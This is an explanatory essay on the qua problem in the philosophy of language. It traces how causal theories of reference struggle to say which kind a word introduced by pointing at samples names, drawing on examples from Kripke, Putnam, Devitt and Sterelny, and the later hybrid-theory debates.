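# The qua problem: which kind does a word name when it is introduced by pointing at samples?

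## How can pointing at samples give a word its meaning?

A natural kind term is a word, such as "gold", "water", "tiger" or "elm", for a grouping that exists in nature. Philosophers contrast these groupings with ones that people create for their own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives zinc as an example of the first sort, and culinary vegetables and cars manufactured in Germany as examples of the second. An old question in the philosophy of language is how natural kind terms come to apply to the things they do. "Gold" applies to the metal in a wedding ring and equally to metal in rock that nobody will ever dig up. Something connects the word with all gold and nothing else, although the people who first used the word can have handled only a few lumps of the metal.

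Since the 1970s many philosophers have answered that somebody pointed at those lumps and used a word, and the word came to name whatever is of the same kind as they are. The qua problem is a difficulty for this answer ("qua" is Latin for "as" or "in the capacity of"). Any lump of gold belongs to many kinds at once, and the philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny asked what makes the word name one of these kinds and not another. The theory they were questioning began as a reaction against an older one.

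### The older view: a word refers to whatever fits a description

Until the 1970s, every popular account of how names refer was a description theory of some sort (Devitt 2021, *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*). Descriptivism is the view that a word refers to whatever fits the description that competent speakers attach to it. For example, speakers associate "Gödel" with "the person who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", so the name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel because he proved it. For a kind term, the description is a list of features, usually ones that anybody can observe. A tiger is a large, four-legged, meat-eating cat with a tawny coat and dark stripes. Kant treated being a yellow metal as part of the concept of gold. On a more forgiving version, the cluster theory, a thing need only fit enough of the list, so a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger.

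Descriptivism is attractive partly because it explains how two words for one thing can differ in meaning. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, the first for its appearance in the evening and the second for its appearance in the morning. People had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but no one could have needed to discover that Hesperus is Hesperus. This difference is easy to understand if each name has its own description. Descriptivism also makes reference seem straightforward, since a word refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it.

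### Ignorance and error

Saul Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures from 1970, argued that ordinary speakers do not know enough for descriptivism to be true. If a speaker's description determined what a name referred to, a speaker with no identifying description would refer to nothing, and a speaker with a false one would refer to whatever it happened to fit. Kripke gave a counterexample to each prediction. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something", which does not distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, and still refer to Feynman by name. Many people believe only one thing about Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms for arithmetic, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If so, these people have a false belief about Peano rather than a true belief about Dedekind.

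Devitt, who with Sterelny named this the argument from ignorance and error, thinks it is about as close to a knock-down argument as philosophy offers. He stresses how ordinary the cases are. It is easy to find more like them without imagining anything strange.

Speakers can also use a kind term successfully when they know little about the kind or are wrong about it. Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and not to beeches. Sailors who steered by magnetised needles were talking about magnets for centuries before physicists could explain magnetism. Laymen took whales for fish, and on Kripke's account the biologist who denied this was correcting them about the same animals they had been talking about. If "whale" had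 meant a certain sort of fish, the biologist would have had to report that there were no whales.

Kripke's best-known kind examples concern gold. In one, a peculiarity of the air around gold mines makes a blue metal look yellow to everybody who works there. If the illusion were discovered, he argued, the newspapers would announce that gold is blue, not that gold does not exist. Conversely, iron pyrites looks like gold to the untrained eye but is not gold. So fitting the familiar description is neither necessary nor sufficient for being gold.

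Devitt puts Kripke's arguments about gold and tigers mostly under a different heading from the elm, "unwanted necessity". If being yellow were part of what "gold" means, gold would have to be yellow in every possible circumstance, and it does not have to be. The elm is a purer case of a speaker who lacks the knowledge that descriptivism requires. Devitt also allows that the argument may not apply to some general words. Perhaps every competent speaker does associate "bachelor" with "adult unmarried male".

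Descriptivists have tried to repair the theory by changing the description. One proposal is that "Gödel" refers to the man whom most people credit with the incompleteness proof. Kripke replied that this is circular. If everyone in a community fixes the name that way, each of them credits the proof to the man to whom they credit it, which doesn't identify anyone. A cleverer proposal, causal descriptivism, says that the speaker associates the name with "whatever stands in relation R to my use of this name", where R is the causal relation that opponents of descriptivism appeal to. Devitt objects that this credits every speaker with knowledge of R, which even the theorists can't claim to have found. He also objects that if the thing does stand in R to the name, R is enough to explain the reference and the description is unnecessary. The second objection looks harder to answer, since it applies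 even if every speaker does associate the name with that description.

### Naming a kind from samples

Kripke proposed that natural kind terms work much more like proper names than philosophers had supposed. Parents naming the baby in front of them need no description to single the child out from everyone else who will ever live. Kripke asked his audience to imagine gold getting its name in a similar ceremony, though he conceded that the scene is artificial. Someone points at some items and declares that gold is the substance instantiated by all of them, or almost all. The words "almost all" allow for a piece of fool's gold in the pile.

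In this picture, colour and weight help people find more of the stuff, but they do not define it. Gold found later may lack a feature of the first samples. It might be white, for example, when they were yellow. A new piece is gold because it is the same substance as the old pieces, and chemists discovered that this substance is the element with atomic number 79. On Kripke's view, their discovery did not change the meaning of the word, because people had used "gold" from the start for a certain kind of thing, whatever its nature turned out to be.

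Putnam had reached similar conclusions independently. In a 1970 paper, he wrote that calling something a lemon suggests that some "essential nature" it shares with other lemons accounts for its yellow peel, and he left it to science to say what that nature is. He also seems to have coined the label "natural kind term". Wikforss, in *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?*, finds no use of it before the writings of Putnam and Kripke in the 1970s.

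In Putnam's 1973 paper the notion of sameness gets a more exact treatment. Someone points to a glass and tells a listener that the liquid in it is water. The speaker takes for granted that this liquid bears a certain relation to most of the stuff that people around him have called "water". Putnam writes the relation as same-L, short for "is the same liquid as". If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker was wrong to take this for granted and does not want the definition to stand. If it holds an ordinary sample, the definition gives a necessary and sufficient condition:

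*x* is water if and only if *x* bears same-L to the liquid in this glass.

The condition does not include being clear or quenching thirst. It also applies to imaginary situations, where liquids are still compared with the liquid in the actual glass. Putnam calls same-L a theoretical relation, meaning that scientists may need an indefinite amount of investigation to discover whether two liquids stand in it. A speaker in 1750 could therefore use "water" under a condition that nobody yet knew how to test.

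Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rain, also called "water", has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs about what they drank. Yet on Putnam's view the Earth speaker's word "water" applied to H2O and his double's applied to XYZ, because each man's word applied to whatever had the same underlying nature as the samples around him.

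*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes this as the standard intuition among philosophers of language, and the intuition helped turn many of them away from description theories of kind terms. Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss object that the theory behind it, Kripke and Putnam's, depends on a picture of natural kinds that many philosophers of science reject, in which the members of a kind all share a hidden microstructure that explains how they look and behave. Raatikainen, in *Natural Kind Terms Again*, grants that strong claims of this type fail, particularly in biology, but denies that the theory needs them. The underlying nature could be descent from the right ancestors, and it could leave some borderline cases undecided. Martí, who has defended the Kripke-Putnam account, lists contributions to the dispute as late as 2022. For the qua problem, it matters only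 that samples of a kind share some underlying nature, whether a structure or a history.

### Grounding and borrowing

Few people who use the word "gold" have ever named anything by pointing at it, and many who use the word "elm" have never knowingly seen one. The theory therefore has two parts. The first is grounding, the event in which contact with samples ties a word to what it names. Kripke calls this event a baptism, and others call it a dubbing. The second is reference borrowing, in which other people later pick up the word in conversation and with it the ability to refer to the same thing.

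Borrowing explains how speakers can refer to things they know little about or are wrong about. The man who knows almost nothing about Feynman got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who had met Feynman. Kripke thought that kind terms pass from speaker to speaker in the same way. He required only that the borrower, on learning the word, intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. A borrower who later forgets or misremembers who taught him the word can still refer with it. According to Devitt, critics often misread Kripke as requiring speakers to defer to their teacher every time they use the word, when he required an intention only at the moment of learning.

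Kripke did not claim to have a complete theory of reference. A chain of speakers may well run from children who talk about Santa Claus back to a historical saint, but the children are presumably not talking about him. So a causal chain is not enough by itself to fix what a word refers to, and Kripke left open what else is needed.

Putnam added that a community shares the work of using its words, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people buy or wear gold, but only a few can test whether a ring is really gold, and the rest rely on them when in doubt. This explains how Putnam could use "elm" properly without being able to recognise an elm. As he points out, it does not explain his own example of water, because in 1750 there were no experts on the composition of water to rely on. Something about the samples must have settled what "water" referred to.

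Kripke said much less about grounding. He wrote that a reference may be fixed by description or by ostension (pointing), but he did not explain how pointing fixes it. Devitt has tried to explain this for proper names. On his view, a name is grounded in an object through the causal link between the object and a person who perceives and attends to it. He adds that after the first baptism, later uses of the name in the presence of its bearer ground it again. Raatikainen suggests that such multiple grounding may make a word's reference more determinate over time. Multiple grounding helps with kind terms because, as Kripke noticed, gold may have been discovered many times in many places, and nobody could say which pieces were the original sample.

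The qua problem is about grounding. Borrowers take over whatever reference the word already has, so if the people who pointed at the samples did not settle which kind they were naming, those who later learn the word from them will not settle it either.

### From a thing to a kind

With a proper name, the namer perceives the thing named, as when parents look at their baby and name it. Someone who introduces "gold" by pointing at a nugget perceives only that particular nugget, but the word names a kind, and the nugget is one instance among countless others that the namer will never come across. On the causal picture, as the philosopher Jody Azzouni puts it, we use the samples we have in hand to refer to an entire kind. Devitt's causal link explains how the namer is connected to the nugget, but it does not yet explain how he refers to the kind.

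The phrase "the same kind as this" was supposed to link the sample to a kind, but it does so only if it is clear what being the same kind involves. Kripke conceded that so far as "same kind" is vague, the original notion of gold is vague too, but he said that the vagueness ordinarily does not matter in practice. Wikforss considers the problem more serious, because every object is an instance of infinitely many kinds, many of them natural, so an intention to name "the underlying kind" will most likely fail to single one out. For the word to name gold, something has to connect this piece of metal to that kind in particular, and neither Kripke nor Putnam explained in any detail what does.

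## What does pointing at a sample leave open?

Sterelny named the difficulty in *Natural Kind Terms* (1983), and he and Devitt made it widely known through their textbook *Language and Reality* (1987, second edition 1999). One of their examples is the echidna, a spiny animal from Australia and New Guinea. Suppose somebody points at one and introduces the word "echidna". The animal is an echidna, but also a monotreme (a member of the small group of egg-laying mammals that includes the platypus), a mammal and a vertebrate. On the causal theory, the word applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the sample. "But which underlying nature?" Devitt and Sterelny ask. "The sample shares many."

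The answer affects which sentences are true. If the namer grounded the word "echidna" in the animal qua monotreme, then "Platypuses are echidnas" is true. If he grounded it in the animal qua mammal, "Dogs are echidnas" is also true, and if he grounded it in the animal qua vertebrate, so is "Trout are echidnas."

A word introduced by pointing at a sample can name a broader kind than the narrowest one to which the sample belongs. Zoologists recognise four living species of echidna, and English speakers call all four "echidnas", although the animal in front of the namer belongs to only one of them. Crane (2021), in *Two approaches to natural kinds*, argues more generally that ordinary speakers talk about genera more often than about species, so a theory can't assume that whoever names an animal means its species.

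A descriptivist has less trouble here. If "echidna" means "spiny animal that lays eggs", it doesn't apply to platypuses, because they have no spines. Causal theorists have given up such descriptions, so they need something else to separate echidnas from the other monotremes.

### Individual, part or kind?

Pointing at a sample leaves more than the kind undecided. According to *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* (Papic 2024), Sterelny's original paper posed the problem in three forms. First, nothing obvious determines whether the namer is naming an individual or a property (naming a kind counts here as naming a property, such as being an elephant). Second, if he is naming an individual, it could be any of several overlapping things. Third, if he is naming a property, it could be any of the many properties the sample has.

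In Papic's example, someone who says "I dub you 'Felix'" in front of a newborn kitten might be naming the cat, the cat without its hair, or the cat during those few seconds. Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, discusses a similar example from Devitt and Sterelny, a cat called Nana. Whoever named Nana saw her for a limited time, and may have seen only part of her as she peered around a corner, yet the name covers the whole cat for her whole life. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, quotes Sterelny's later question of why his concept of Mick Jagger is a concept of Jagger and not of Jagger's voice or lips.

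Properties raise the same difficulty. A kitten used as a sample may also be soft and orange, and a gold nugget also has a shape and a colour. The philosopher Penelope Maddy, whom Jutronić also discusses, concedes on behalf of causal theorists that pointing does not pick out the metal rather than its shape or colour.

For words like "gold" and "echidna" the important choice is between kinds, and the rest of the discussion concerns only that choice. We can grant that the namer has somehow singled out whole objects and wants a word for a kind of thing. He may even want a word for a natural kind. That rules out some candidates, such as *zoo exhibit*, but it leaves *monotreme* and *mammal*, which are natural kinds just as *echidna* is.

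Nathan Salmon proposed that an organism belongs to at most one species and a substance to at most one substance kind, which would shorten the list. Crane replies that the principle about substances is false of the kinds that scientists use. One such kind is the Newtonian fluid, which has constant viscosity. Physicists use general laws to explain and predict how these fluids behave, and the kind includes fluids with different chemical compositions, such as water and air. A glass of water is therefore a sample of at least two scientific kinds, neither of which contains the other. Crane finds the principle about species more plausible, but it helps only with words that people introduce as names of species.

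### One green stone, four candidate kinds

A stone is a convenient test case because its chemistry is simple. Nephrite, one of the two materials that dealers sell as jade, consists of microscopic interlocking fibres of tremolite and actinolite, closely related minerals with the general formula Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂. Both are amphiboles, a large group of silicates in which silicon and oxygen form double chains. Hornblende, usually black or dark green, is also an amphibole. Jadeite, the other jade material, is a different mineral, NaAlSi₂O₆. It is a pyroxene, a silicate built on single chains. Quartz is silicon dioxide, SiO₂, and belongs to neither group.

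Colour is a poor guide to any of this. Nephrite gets its usual green from iron, and nephrite with very little iron is white or cream. Jadeite can also be green. (Strictly, mineralogists treat nephrite as a compact variety of tremolite and actinolite, not as a mineral species of its own. "Mineral" here includes such varieties.)

Suppose a speaker points at a green piece of nephrite and introduces a new word, "tam". The stone is nephrite, an amphibole, a mineral and a green stone. For each kind that "tam" might name, the table shows which of four other objects the word would apply to.

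| If "tam" names | White nephrite | Black hornblende | Green jadeite | Colourless quartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nephrite | tam | not tam | not tam | not tam |
| amphibole | tam | tam | not tam | not tam |
| mineral | tam | tam | tam | tam |
| green stone | not tam | not tam | tam | not tam |

All four candidates include the stone that the speaker pointed at, so the original sample gives no reason to prefer one of them. But no two rows are alike, and the truth of some things speakers eventually say will depend on which kind the word names. Nephrite, amphibole and mineral are nested like echidna, monotreme and mammal. Green stone cuts across them because it includes jadeite but excludes white nephrite, which differs from the sample mainly in having less iron.

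### Adding samples and foils

Speakers rarely stop at one sample. They point at more things of the kind, and they also point at things that don't belong to it and say so. A thing presented as not belonging to the kind is a foil, and the philosophers Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher give foils a place in their own theory of reference. The effect of both on the list of candidates follows from a simple rule:

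A candidate kind survives if and only if it includes every sample and excludes every foil.

A further sample therefore removes any kind that excludes it, and a foil removes any kind that includes it.

Suppose the speaker picks up the white nephrite and says "this is tam too". This rules out green stone but leaves the other three candidates, because white nephrite is nephrite, an amphibole and a mineral. Then he points at the black hornblende and says "but this is not tam". Hornblende is an amphibole and a mineral, so this rules out both and leaves only nephrite.

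No single addition from the table would have been enough. Hornblende alone would leave "green stone" as a candidate, and jadeite alone would leave "amphibole". Using both as foils works as well as using the white sample with hornblende. Quartz is the least useful of the four because, as a foil, it rules out only "mineral".

The speaker's original gesture at the first stone was also compatible with "tam" becoming a word for amphiboles. If the speaker had presented the hornblende as a second sample, that would have ruled out nephrite and green stone as the kind named. Presenting green jadeite as a foil would then have ruled out mineral, leaving amphibole.

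The rule assumes that namers never include a wrong sample, but they sometimes do. If someone mistakenly includes a piece of green jadeite in a pile of nephrite samples, the samples are no longer all nephrite or all amphibole, which leaves mineral and green stone as the candidates. Kripke's "almost all" allows for such mistakes.

Devitt discusses a real dispute over garter snakes in *Type Specimens and Reference*. When biologists name a species or subspecies, they keep a type specimen as the official standard for the name. In 1995 two researchers reported that the 1835 type specimen of the subspecies *Thamnophis sirtalis infernalis* came from the San Francisco Peninsula and belonged to a different subspecies from the red-sided coastal snakes that biologists had been calling *infernalis* for decades. If that specimen alone determined the name's reference, the coastal snakes had never been *infernalis*.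 Devitt finds no biologist in the dispute who drew that conclusion. They argued only about which names to use in future, and the international commission on zoological names kept the established usage and chose a new specimen. Devitt explains this by multiple grounding, arguing that the name's many groundings in coastal snakes far outweighed a few misidentifications.

His explanation fits the case well, but tolerating error creates a problem. If a kind can leave out a few of the samples, a single white piece among fifty green ones no longer rules out green stone. The white piece might be a further sample, showing that colour doesn't matter, or it might be a mistake, and counting samples does not distinguish the two cases.

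### Rivals that no finite set removes

Under the strict rule, samples alone cannot rule out a broader kind that contains all of the intended one, even when nobody makes a mistake. Every piece of nephrite is an amphibole, so a speaker could collect all the nephrite on Earth and amphibole would still be a candidate. More samples can rule out only kinds that are too narrow, such as nephrite from one particular valley. Ruling out broader kinds takes foils, which are examples of what the word does not apply to, and Kripke's imagined ceremony for gold has none.

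A foil rules out only the kinds that include it. The white nephrite and the black hornblende ruled out three of the four candidates, but the list of four was arbitrary. Tremolite and actinolite also grow as separate crystals, which are not nephrite because they lack its dense mesh of fibres. A wider kind that covers both nephrite and these crystals includes both samples and excludes hornblende, so it remains a candidate. The speaker could rule it out by presenting a loose crystal of tremolite as a foil, provided that he had one and saw the need.

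Pointing does not limit the candidates to a finite list. If it did, this procedure would come to an end, because any two candidates that differ in membership differ over at least one object, and presenting that object as a sample or a foil rules out one of them. The speaker would need at most one further object for each rival.

Any finite collection of samples and foils that fits nephrite also fits other classes if the speaker has left some stone unpresented. We can form one by starting with the class of nephrite stones and changing whether it includes one unpresented stone, removing the stone if it is nephrite and adding it if it is not. The new class still includes every sample and excludes every foil, because that stone is neither, so the rule cannot remove the class. Each unpresented stone can go in or out independently, so if *n* stones remain, 2ⁿ classes agree with everything the speaker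 has done. One of these is nephrite and the other 2ⁿ − 1 are rivals, so ten remaining stones give 1,023 rivals.

Philosophers call such classes gerrymandered, after electoral districts whose boundaries a party has drawn to its own advantage. Presenting one of the ten stones would halve the number of surviving classes, but some gerrymandered classes can survive any number of presentations. One such class contains every piece of nephrite that has been presented and every piece of jadeite that has not. Among presented stones, it includes exactly the nephrite, so no sample or foil could rule it out. But among stones that nobody has presented, it includes all the jadeite and none of the nephrite.

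Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" works in the same way. On one common definition, it applies to observed things that are green and unobserved things that are blue, so every observed green emerald is also grue. Warren, in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, describes the popular reply that an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. A defender of "grue" can insist instead that the emerald would still have been grue, and so would not have been green. Someone who uses the reply to settle a disagreement about which word describes a real similarity therefore seems to assume the answer.

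Most people would reasonably object that these classes are not kinds, because their members do not resemble one another in any way that matters. But resemblance is difficult to define without circularity. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) considered the suggestion that one thing is more similar to a second than to a third if it shares more properties with the second. He objected that this only moves the problem to what counts as a property. If every class of objects counts, the suggestion fails, because any two of *n* objects belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Two pieces of nephrite would then share no more properties than a piece of nephrite and a teapot.

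Samples and foils can therefore pick out a kind only if something already favours some groupings over others. That might be the structure of nature, the way people perceive things, or the namer's intention. But ruling out the gerrymandered classes would solve only part of the qua problem. Monotremes are a natural kind, and so are amphiboles. A theory that admits only natural kinds still has to explain why "echidna" does not apply to the platypus, which is also a monotreme.

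### Wittgenstein, Quine and the sceptic about rules

Doubts about pointing are older than the causal theory. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone pointing at two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". The learner might suppose that "two" names this particular group of nuts. The teacher can say "this number is called 'two'", but then the learner must already understand "number". Wittgenstein concluded that pointing explains a word only to someone who already knows the word's role. In his example, the teacher's word already has a meaning, which the learner may misunderstand. The qua problem also arises for the person who first introduces a word, before it has any meaning.

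In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine gives a case where more pointing doesn't help. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary stage of a rabbit", and anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage of it. Amphibole and nephrite are easier to separate, because a piece of hornblende is amphibole but not nephrite. The choice between the meanings Quine considers is more like the choice between Nana and a part of Nana than the choice between echidnas and monotremes.

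The larger difference is that Devitt and Sterelny assume reference is determinate. Quine held that several incompatible translations could fit all the evidence there is, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. Devitt and Sterelny do not doubt that "echidna" refers to echidnas and not to monotremes in general. They ask what makes this so, in order to point out a gap in a theory of reference.

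Kripke later described a sceptic who does argue for something like that, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In Douglas's account of the argument, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The right answer would then be 5. All the person's past calculations fit both functions, just as every sample and foil fits both nephrite and its gerrymandered rivals. The sceptic argues that nothing else about the person, such as his dispositions or experiences, favours plus either, and concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word.

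A causal theory might answer him by appealing to a word's causal history, which is a fact about the world, but Martin Kusch, a philosopher who has defended Kripke's argument, thinks that the qua problem prevents this. He imagines a sceptic who claims that the name "Kripke" refers to "Kripnam", who is Kripke before 2006 and Putnam afterwards. The causal theorist can reply that Putnam played no part in the baptism. But to explain why the name refers to a whole person and not to a few minutes of one, the theorist may have to say that the baptiser was thinking of an individual. The sceptic can then claim that "individual" meant "quindividual", something spread over stages of two people. Douglas describes the result as a dilemma: the theory can't answer the qua problem without a description in the baptiser's mind, but any such description gives the sceptic something to reinterpret.

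Douglas responds that a linguistic community accepts or rejects uses of "individual" under conditions that result from the word's causal history. These conditions exclude quindividuals, so the baptiser's words are not open to just any reading the sceptic proposes. Jutronić objects that this has more to do with how later speakers use a word than with how its first use got a reference, and the objection seems right for the qua problem. The way people have used "echidna" can explain why it names echidnas only if something first connects their early uses to echidnas rather than to monotremes in general.

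Devitt and Sterelny do not need to answer the sceptic to solve their own problem, whether or not Douglas can answer him. They can assume that words such as "animal" and "individual" have their ordinary meanings, and ask whether thinking of the sample as an animal, for example, is enough to settle what the new word names.

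## Does adding a category word settle which kind is meant?

In a passage of *Language and Reality* that Jutronić quotes, Devitt and Sterelny suggest that the namer must at some level think of whatever is causing their experience under a general term, or sortal, such as "animal" or "material object". On this view, whoever named the echidna thought of it as an animal, perhaps without being aware of doing so. The theory is a hybrid because it requires both causal contact with a sample and a true description of the sample in the namer's mind.

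The description can be very general. "Animal" applies to echidnas, trout and beetles, so a namer can think of the sample as an animal without knowing how echidnas differ from other animals. According to the causal half of the theory, the word then applies to whatever shares the sample's underlying nature. But the description has to be true. If the sample is not an animal, the grounding fails and the word refers to nothing.

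These conditions apply only to people who ground the word. Someone who borrows "echidna" can refer to echidnas while believing that they are plants. Devitt and Sterelny can therefore keep the argument from ignorance and error and still place conditions on the namer. Other hybrid theorists require a different description. Stanford and Kitcher, for example, require the namer to describe some of the sample's properties and suppose that those properties have a common cause.

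### Colours, parts and failed names

The category rules out several candidates that pointing leaves open. If the namer thinks of the kitten as an animal, and means to name that animal or its kind, the word can't name the kitten's colour or its whiskers, because neither is an animal. For the same reason, "Nana" names a whole cat and not the part of her that the namer saw.

A category word can help settle which kind is meant only if it excludes something. "Thing" excludes nothing, since a colour, a part and a kind are all things in the loosest sense. "Physical thing" is hardly better, because a tiger's tail is as physical as the tiger. Devitt and Sterelny's second example, "material object", seems to exclude almost as little.

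The hybrid theory can also explain why some names fail to refer. Nineteenth-century astronomers named a planet "Vulcan" because they thought it was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and earlier chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning materials gave off. Neither the planet nor the substance exists. Something real prompted each name (Mercury's orbit and fire, respectively), so a theory that relies on causal contact alone seems to imply that both names refer. Devitt and Sterelny can deny this because the description in the namer's mind was false of whatever he was in contact with.

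The category word "planet" is enough to explain why "Vulcan" refers to nothing, since no planet caused the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But a category word doesn't explain why "phlogiston" and "witch" fail to refer. Smoke is a substance, and those whom courts condemned as witches were people, so the samples fit the categories "substance" and "person". To explain why "witch" refers to nobody, a hybrid theorist has to add a much more specific condition, such as having made a pact with the Devil.

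### Which kind of mineral?

Choosing between kinds is harder. If the speaker who introduced "tam" thinks of his green piece of nephrite as a mineral, he is not naming its colour. *Green stone* is also ruled out, provided the word applies to whatever shares the sample's underlying nature, because green jadeite is a green stone but differs from the sample in composition and structure. If he means some particular kind of mineral, *mineral* in general is ruled out too. But nephrite and amphibole are both kinds of mineral, and the stone has the underlying nature of each, so thinking of it as a mineral gives no reason to prefer one of them.

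A narrower category leaves the same difficulty among narrower kinds. If the speaker thinks of the stone as an amphibole, he is presumably naming some kind of amphibole, but that could be nephrite or the wider kind that also includes loose crystals of tremolite and actinolite. He needs a category that specifies a rank, such as "variety of mineral", and it has to be the right rank. Nephrite is not a mineral species, so if he thought "mineral species", "tam" would name tremolite or actinolite, depending on the stone's composition.

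The same thing happens with animals. If the namer points at an echidna and adds "animal", the new word could still mean *echidna*, *monotreme* or *mammal*. "Animal species" rules out all three, because each includes several species. To give "echidna" its ordinary meaning, the namer would have to think of the sample as a member of a zoological family, the rank between genus and order. Few namers can have thought this, since people were naming animals long before Linnaeus and his successors devised a system of ranks.

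A hybrid theorist therefore has to choose between a broad category and a specific one. Almost any namer could have a broad category such as "animal" in mind, but it would leave several kinds as candidates. A category specific enough to single out one of them would require knowledge that many namers lacked, which was Kripke's objection to descriptivism.

Jutronić raises a related objection to Amie Thomasson, a philosopher who builds on the hybrid theory. Thomasson holds that the name "Hokusai" refers to the painter because the people who named him implicitly intended to name a human being. Jutronić replies that this doesn't specify exactly what they intended, which is the point at issue in the qua problem. The reply seems too strong for "Hokusai", since only one human being was being named and "human being" therefore comes close to settling what was meant. But it is right about kind terms,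 because one animal belongs to many kinds of animal.

### When the category is false

Some philosophers find it hard to accept that a false category makes a name fail to refer. Putnam imagined discovering that cats are automata, and Kripke added the possibility that they are demons planted by a magician. Kripke was inclined to say that cats had turned out not to be animals, not that there had never been any cats. But if the people who named cats thought of them as animals, the hybrid theory implies that "cat" would never have referred to anything, because their description would have been false.

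A hybrid theorist can reply that the namers also thought of cats more broadly, perhaps as creatures of some kind, and that this was enough. People do put a thing into several categories at once, but the theory then needs a rule for which category must be true of the samples. The rule would matter in real cases such as "whale". Many speakers took whales for fish, so "whale" referred to nothing if "fish" had to be true of the samples, but it could still refer if only "animal" did.

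Another possibility is that the old description of whales as fish was true. Michael Devitt and Brian Porter, in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, agree with the philosopher John Dupré that English speakers once used "fish" in a sense that included whales. The demon cats can't be explained this way, because there is no similar history in their case.

The philosopher Richard Miller mentions magnets as a further example, because medieval scholars referred to them despite being badly wrong about their underlying nature. This objection is weaker, because someone with a mistaken theory of magnetism could still put magnets in a correct category, such as by classing a lodestone as a stone.

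Ordinary speakers do not all share Kripke's inclination about cats. Nick Braisby and colleagues tested it in 1996 with stories about cats and other familiar kinds. In one, a cat called Tibby turns out to be a robot controlled from Mars. According to Devitt and Porter, only 58 per cent of responses in one experiment and 76 per cent in another fitted the causal theory's predictions. But a significant number of participants contradicted themselves, judging the statements that Tibby was a cat and that she was not a cat to be either both true or both false. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from confusion about the story.

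Thomasson describes a case in which it seems more natural to say that the naming fails. Ornithologists find what looks like a new race of sparrows in the Florida Keys and call them "Key sparrows". Later they learn that all the birds they saw were sophisticated robots, planted by a birdwatcher who wanted glory. Thomasson thinks we would say that there are no Key sparrows, not that Key sparrows are little robots. The hybrid theory gives this result directly, because the ornithologists thought of the robots as birds.

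Jaakko Reinikainen, who defends a purely causal theory, believes that the ornithologists named the robots by accident. They meant to name a race of sparrows and failed, but people who fail to do one thing often do another unintentionally. Reinikainen thinks a hybrid theorist has to explain why that could not happen here. He finds support in Julian Dodd's criticism of Thomasson, which suggests that the ornithologists might keep the name for the robots after learning the truth.

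However, what people did with the name after the discovery would be weak evidence. If they kept it, they might be introducing it a second time under a new description, and if they called it empty, that might only be because, as Reinikainen points out, this is a good way to retire a word. The two theories disagree about what was true before the discovery. If an ornithologist had pointed at one of the robots and said "That's a Key sparrow," the statement would have been true on Reinikainen's view but not on Thomasson's.

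The name also contains the word "sparrow", which may make Thomasson's verdict more tempting than it should be. Ron Mallon's example avoids this problem. Adam looks at an elephant and introduces the word "elephant", intending to name an animal species. On the hybrid theory, the word would have referred to nothing if the creature had been a robot, because Adam intended to name an animal species and none would have been in front of him. Max Deutsch, a causal theorist, holds that Adam would have named the robot's kind anyway.

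Yet Deutsch sides with Thomasson about the Key sparrows. He says that a causal theorist can allow some names to get their reference partly through a description, and that "Key sparrow" may be one of them. Reinikainen objects that the two cases look very similar. Unless Deutsch has an independent way of telling which names depend on descriptions, he is sorting the examples to fit his intuitions. A hybrid theorist avoids this charge by treating both names as failures, and Reinikainen avoids it by treating both as successes. Both positions are consistent, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer either, and the intuitions about robots and demons support different answers.

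### Where does the category come from?

In Genesis, Adam is the first person to name any animal, so he could not have borrowed the word "animal" from anyone. If he had to think of the elephant as an animal, he already had some way to think about animals in general, and the purely causal theorist asks how he acquired it.

Suppose somebody grounded "animal" in samples, as Adam grounded "elephant". Every sample was also a living thing and a physical object, so on the hybrid theory the namer needed a further category, perhaps "living thing", to settle which of these he was naming. But the same reasoning applies to how "living thing" got its reference. Each step requires a more general term than the last, and the series ends in terms such as "thing", which exclude nothing and so cannot settle which kind is meant.

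Devitt and Sterelny themselves use an argument of this form against descriptivism. A description theory explains the reference of "bachelor" by that of "adult", "unmarried" and "male", and then has to explain the reference of those words. "Description theories pass the referential buck, but the buck must stop somewhere", as Devitt and Porter put it. They think the regress ends with words whose reference depends at least partly on direct causal relations to the world. But partial dependence does not stop the regress about "animal", because if every grounding needs a true description as well as causal contact, the descriptive part always depends on something earlier.

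Reinikainen also cites evidence about children from the psychologist Paul Bloom. Children learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle". Adults talk to them more about cars than about vehicles, but apparently this doesn't fully explain the order, because children also find it more natural to classify a new object as a dog than as an animal. If the first speakers were like children in this respect, they could name kinds of animal before they could describe anything as an animal. Reinikainen admits that this argument is less secure than his others, since nobody knows how language began.

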